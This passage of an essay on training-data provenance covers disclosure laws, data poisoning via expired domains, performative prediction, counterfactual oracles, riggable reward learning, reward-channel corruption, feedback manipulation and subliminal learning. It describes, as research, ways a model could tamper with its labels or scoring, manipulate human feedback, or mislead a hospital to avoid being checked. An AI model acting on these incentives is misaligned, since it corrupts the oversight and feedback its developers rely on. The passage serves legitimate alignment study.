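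Huang and colleagues compare whole collections instead. They have the model generate a large sample of text and test whether its content and wording resemble the clinic's data more than chance would explain. Paraphrasing hides individual sentences, but characteristic terms tend to survive along with the medical knowledge the developer wants the model to keep. According to the paper, the test works even after paraphrasing, and even when the developer trains the final model on another model's outputs. The auditor needs a sample of the original data for comparison, and the method could also help someone extract private information from a model.

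### What the disclosure laws require

Two laws now require developers to publicly describe their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the main public data sets and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must also say whether they used licensed private data, data from their own users or AI-generated data, but they generally don't have to name the companies that sold them licences.

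California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. A developer must post a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of its data sets, roughly how many data points they contain and when it collected them. The developer must also disclose in the summary whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic content.

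Neither law requires disclosure of what a supplier gains from the model's answers, or what larger set its data came from. In California, the implant maker might appear as the owner of a data set, without any mention of the 91 missing records. Its website would probably not appear in the European summary, because a small site falls below the top 10%. That cutoff makes sense for copyright, where volume matters, but it suits this problem badly because a small site may supply most of what the model learns about a subject that few others write about.

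Enforcement is stronger in Europe than in California. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's preamble, regulators should check that a summary exists, without checking the training data work by work for copyright. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement is likely to depend on California's general unfair competition law.

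### The collector's own interest

The collector is also an interested party when it describes its data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, attributes the secrecy of the large developers to economic and proprietary motives. A detailed list of training data could help competitors copy a model and help copyright owners sue. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

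A developer that has to publish something will therefore tend to be vague, and it can truthfully describe almost anything as "publicly available web data." But when every developer answers the same specific questions, an evasive answer stands out, and readers can be as suspicious of it as they would be of an implant maker that stays silent. The European template has this advantage over California's high-level summary.

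Some developers couldn't give a full account of their training data even if they wanted to. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that more and more models train on the output of other models, whose own sources are secret. A developer can name the model that wrote its synthetic data without knowing whose text shaped that data.

### Who uses a published list

Naming suppliers makes lying riskier for them, as audits do. If there is a 5% chance that somebody traces the implant maker's false data back to it, the fine must be at least $95 million to deter a lie that earns $5 million if undetected. If a record of suppliers raises the chance to 50%, a fine of $5 million is enough. This works only on suppliers with a reputation to lose. A company that publishes through dozens of anonymous websites can abandon any that are found to carry false data.

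Other suppliers can use the same list to decide where to put their text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, a comment on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so getting 250 comments through would take about 190,000 attempts. If a supplier could use a published list to pick pages where the chance was 5%, it would need only 5,000 attempts.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that such targeting can be cheap. Some large image collections are public lists of web addresses, and some of the domain names in those addresses had expired. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired names and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. Anyone who downloaded the collection afterwards would have received whatever the new owner put at those addresses.

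One defence is to publish a hash of each file along with its address, so that later downloaders can discard anything that has changed. They would also lose files changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing an image. Another defence is to publish the list only after training has ended, which protects the current model but still helps people who want to influence the next one, because developers tend to return to the same sites. A collector could instead give the full list to an auditor and publish only a summary, which hides the targets but leaves the public dependent on the auditor.

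Publishers can also learn from the lists that somebody has used their work, and some respond by withdrawing it. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains that appear in common training sets. It found that within a year, the owners of more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in one of these sets, C4, had completely blocked AI crawlers. Publishers who want the widest possible audience for their message have no reason to block them.

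## What if the model influences the data it learns from?

A model can also influence its own training data. Suppose a hospital group retrains its implant model every year. When the model predicts that a device will fail, surgeons watch that patient more closely and operate sooner, and each operation enters the next year's records as a failure. Clinics may use the model to draft follow-up notes, which later become training text. If the developer trains the model on surgeons' ratings of its answers, those answers can affect the surgeons who rate them.

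A model can influence the data it learns from without having an interest in it. An interested party has something to gain, and for a model the closest thing to a gain is a better score in training. So a model becomes an interested supplier when training rewards it for how its outputs change the data. If no reward depends on that change, the result can still be harmful, but it is closer to accidental bias.

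### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts that a company's share price will fall to zero. Investors and customers lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the forecast comes true. A forecast of $50 might have been off by several dollars, so the model could get a better score for accuracy by making the forecast that ruins the company.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced that term for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

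Write D(θ) for the data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with each record z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces, so that retraining on this data returns the same model. A version of the paper's coin-flip example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a firm's chance of surviving the year depends on the published forecast q:

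chance of survival = 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5).

| Forecast | Actual chance of survival | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The 75% forecast is stable and correct. The 83.3% forecast overstates the chance of survival, but it is optimal because it makes survival more likely and therefore easier to predict.

If the developer starts at 70% and keeps retraining on what happened, the forecast goes to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. Perdomo's team proved that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Each round treats the latest data as fixed, so retraining stops at 75% instead of continuing to 83.3%. A developer who released many models and kept the one with the lowest error would end up at 83.3%. Ordinary retraining therefore gives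 a model influence over its data without giving it an interest, but selecting models by their results can give it an interest as well.

A model retrained on its own text can also converge, meaning that it stops changing. A 2023 overview, also titled *Performative Prediction*, cites a proof that this happens for generative models if text from earlier versions makes up a small enough part of the training data. A model that has converged may still be wrong.

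Retraining may never settle on a stable prediction if predictions have large effects on outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people sometimes use a medical prediction to prevent the condition it predicts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Predicting 90% triggers the care, so retraining on the results lowers the prediction to 20%. The care then stops, and the next retraining raises the prediction again.

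A model with the best possible score would predict exactly 70%. These patients would then get no extra care, and 90% of them would die. The model's expected squared error would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction that triggered the care.

### Labelling cases after the model has answered

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called counterfactual oversight, which Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares with the usual way to train a model. Developers normally collect and label data, train the model and then deploy it. The data may go out of date, or the model may have learned a pattern that held only in the training cases. Counterfactual oversight changes the order:

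1. A case arrives, and the model gives its answer.
2. A random draw that the model can't predict determines whether the case will become training data.
3. If the draw selects the case, an evaluator labels it and the model learns from the label.
4. The process continues for as long as the model is in use.

Training cases are drawn at random only after the model has answered, so nothing distinguishes them from other cases when it answers. If the model behaves well on the training cases, it must therefore also behave well in general. Random audits of human suppliers likewise select what to check only after the suppliers have done the work.

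This guarantee is statistical, so the draw can miss rare faults, as an audit can. If evaluators label a random 1% of a million cases, the draw will miss a single disastrous answer 99% of the time. Christiano thought most applications don't need the full procedure, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure draw.

The guarantee also depends on the evaluator, because in Christiano's description the model learns to do what the evaluator would rate highly. If a persuasive but false answer can fool the evaluator, the model will learn to give such answers both in training and in use. The draw doesn't solve the share-price problem either, because the label also has to be independent of the model's answer. If the label is the price after investors have read the forecast, a forecast of zero still gets a perfect score.

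### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggest how to get such labels. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is superintelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If F is the quantity in question, a is the answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, then

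reward = I × S(F, a).

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Forecasting a share price of zero no longer brings a high reward, because a hidden forecast can't bankrupt the company and a published one gets no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to reach the same conclusion. What happens in the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

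Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the forecast was published, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero.

The network's published forecasts were still wrong. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. If the developer had instead retrained the network on public results, its forecast for this company would have settled at 10.5, which comes true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle therefore helps someone who wants to know what would happen without the forecast, but not someone who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is published.

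The design also restricts which questions people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on the second one's effect. Rival firms with separate oracles would have a similar problem, since hiding one firm's forecast leaves the others public.

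In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) explained that this design and Christiano's are essentially the same, because an "erasure" means that a random draw has selected the case for training. In Dai's version, the oracle keeps learning from labels while in use. The people who produce the labels may see the question but not the oracle's answer.

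Old data can't replace these hidden cases. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses oracles trained on historical records. These records don't determine whether the oracle will predict the real world or a counterfactual one. Its forecasts had no effect before anyone used it, so both kinds of prediction fit the records equally well.

The hospital group could apply the idea by hiding the model's predictions from surgeons for a random sample of patients and training only on those patients' outcomes. This would be hard to justify if the model's advice was good.

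### How far the protection extends

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Dai's post that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable enough system might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model to reduce its loss, wouldn't optimise for tampering. He considered tampering a problem of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective its developers intended.

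Dai at first thought that solving inner alignment would answer Turner's objection, but then noticed that a model that really aimed to bring its answer close to the label could do so by changing the label. To be safe, the model would have to act as if it had no influence on the label even if it did, and Dai thought it might be hard to train such an unnatural kind of agent.

Another commenter, Ofer, described a procedure that randomises a model's parameters whenever it fails and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. After a long time, the procedure will probably have produced a model whose behaviour also helps it succeed in later cases, perhaps by making them easier. Ofer later withdrew the claim that this reasoning applies to common learning algorithms. The reasoning still applies to a developer who keeps whichever model has performed best, as with the 83.3% forecast.

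Michaël Trazzi's post *problems with counterfactual oracles* prompted a discussion of whether the idea is useful for anything except isolated oracles. One participant doubted that it would reduce manipulation in systems that learn what people want by working with them, and asked for an analysis of why manipulation happens. Another replied that a model has an incentive to manipulate when the collector produces the training signal after the model's output has affected the world, so the collector should produce the signal first. But this participant admitted that nobody had worked out how capable an oracle could become before the design stopped being safe.

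I find the reply convincing for a forecaster that can't reach its labels or its scoring system. It doesn't help with a system that can break into them, because the design assumes they are secure.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method avoids the need to hide answers by having the decision-maker ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, for example the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. This removes the original feedback, because each forecast already takes the action into account. But the forecaster can now influence which action the decision-maker chooses.

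With the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster in the intensive care example expects a score of −0.50 if the patients get the extra care and −0.33 if they don't, because a 90% risk is closer to certainty than a 20% risk. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming that more than 90% would die even with the extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that the claim was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

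Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action no longer benefits a forecaster, because it raises everyone's score equally. For each action, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If both forecasters falsely say that 95% of patients would die with extra care, either can gain by switching to the true 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest forecaster scores −0.50 against the other's −2.41, a net gain of 1.91.

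Hudson proved that every equilibrium leads to the best action, and that only zero-sum scores of this kind can guarantee this without favouring particular outcomes. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If the forecasters are identical copies that always give the same answer, every answer scores zero, true or false, so training has to hold one copy's answer fixed while it adjusts the other. AI debate also makes models compete, but its scores come from a judge rather than from the outcome.

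Hudson tested the method in a toy world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models without the zero-sum score became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. The zero-sum score removed this behaviour faster and more thoroughly than ending the reward for it, but only when the two competing forecasts differed slightly. With identical forecasts, both methods worked about equally well. Hudson hasn't shown that the zero-sum score works with real data or language models.

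### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets how much each course of events is worth, but it is often hard to write down, so developers may have the agent learn it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

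In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if "banker" was the answer, and becoming a doctor earns only 1 point if the answer was "doctor". The table shows three things the child might believe about the parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
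|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin flip | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to learn. In the third row, the child can pick a career by choosing whom to ask, much as an implant maker can choose a follow-up period that suits it.

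A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent can only discover them. If μ is a possible state of the world and h is everything the agent has done and seen, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every μ.

In the second row, the parents may disagree, in which case the result depends on the choice of parent. The process is therefore influenceable, but it isn't riggable, because the child doesn't know in advance which parent will give which answer.

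Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent can't change the facts the process depends on. The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

An unriggable process can still reward bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

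Armstrong and colleagues also ran the career example as a small grid game, in which each step subtracted 0.1 points and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it took the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 by the mother's standard. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her anyway, because only her actual answer could change its reward function. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

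Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward function on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent's actual choices then can't change the reward function. They compare this with telling an agent to follow the instructions that somebody would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on, so that any message the agent writes itself has no effect.

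This protection makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A collector who wants to keep correcting the agent therefore has to accept that the agent may have a reason to influence the corrections.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false rewards come from the shower or from its useful work. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible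 strategy.

Cross-checking helps if it gives the agent other views of the same situation. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, and the sensor may fail in at most one room. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the robot can also learn each room's reward from the other room, and in both rooms it observes 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. Any other answer would require failures in both rooms, so these rewards must be correct.

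In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q of them are corrupt. If one place may be corrupt, the agent needs three to be sure of a correct majority. Two were enough in the two-room example only because the observations from both places agreed.

Stories about human values or occasional careful evaluations by people could supply such views. But the guarantee applies better to faulty sensors than to people, who may all make the same mistake.

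### Manipulating someone else's feedback

An agent may also gain by influencing what another agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a hypothetical pandemic in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. The two users want different mixtures of two vaccine types, and each assistant learns its user's preferences from what that user says. If one assistant could poison the other's user, that user would give no feedback, and the other assistant would never learn to work against the first user's preferences.

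Ward proposes building in an assumption that all humans have similar values. The first assistant can then learn about its own user from the other user's statements, so it has a reason to keep the other user talking. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this works only until the assistant has learned enough. Ward agreed this was a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by allowing for preferences that change over time. The assumption of similar values may also be false, and Ward wasn't sure about endorsing it.

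Ward also proved that manipulation can make feedback worthless to everyone. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which people end up behaving in which way, that person's behaviour reveals nothing about what they want. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as an observer can't rule it out.

### Models that write training data for other models

When one model writes training text for another, it can pass on traits, including harmful ones, that the text doesn't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student also developed a preference for owls, although owls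 never appeared in the data.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or a closely matched one. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small parameter change Δ, and the matrix J describes how the shared model's outputs respond to its parameters. With squared loss, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher's outputs on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher. The argument doesn't hold if teacher and student start from different parameters.

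These experiments show that a teacher model can change a student, but not that it has an interest in doing so. Nothing rewarded the teacher for the change, and there is no sign that it chose its numbers for that purpose. But a collector who reads synthetic data for signs of bias could miss this kind of influence completely, so the provenance record should include the base model of whatever wrote the data.

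Text about AI can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% AI-written documents that showed AI systems behaving well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

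The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe action before any chatbot training. The extra documents covered situations from the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

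Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they also helped in new situations, where the bad examples had no effect. Some of the difference remained after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good examples then chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after the later training.

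Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without retraining the base model from scratch. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the unsafe rate after chatbot training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The questions had only two possible answers, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the results are weak evidence about what larger systems would do when they can act. The results also show only that the extra documents had an effect. AI models wrote these documents, but the researchers decided what the AI characters in them would do, and those models gained nothing from the results.

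Researchers could test whether a model has an interest in the training data it writes by asking it to write the same documents twice, telling it once that they will train its successor and once that nobody will use them. If the successor's behaviour affected the writing model's reward, and the first set of documents consistently pushed the successor towards behaviour that increased that reward, the model would be acting as an interested supplier.
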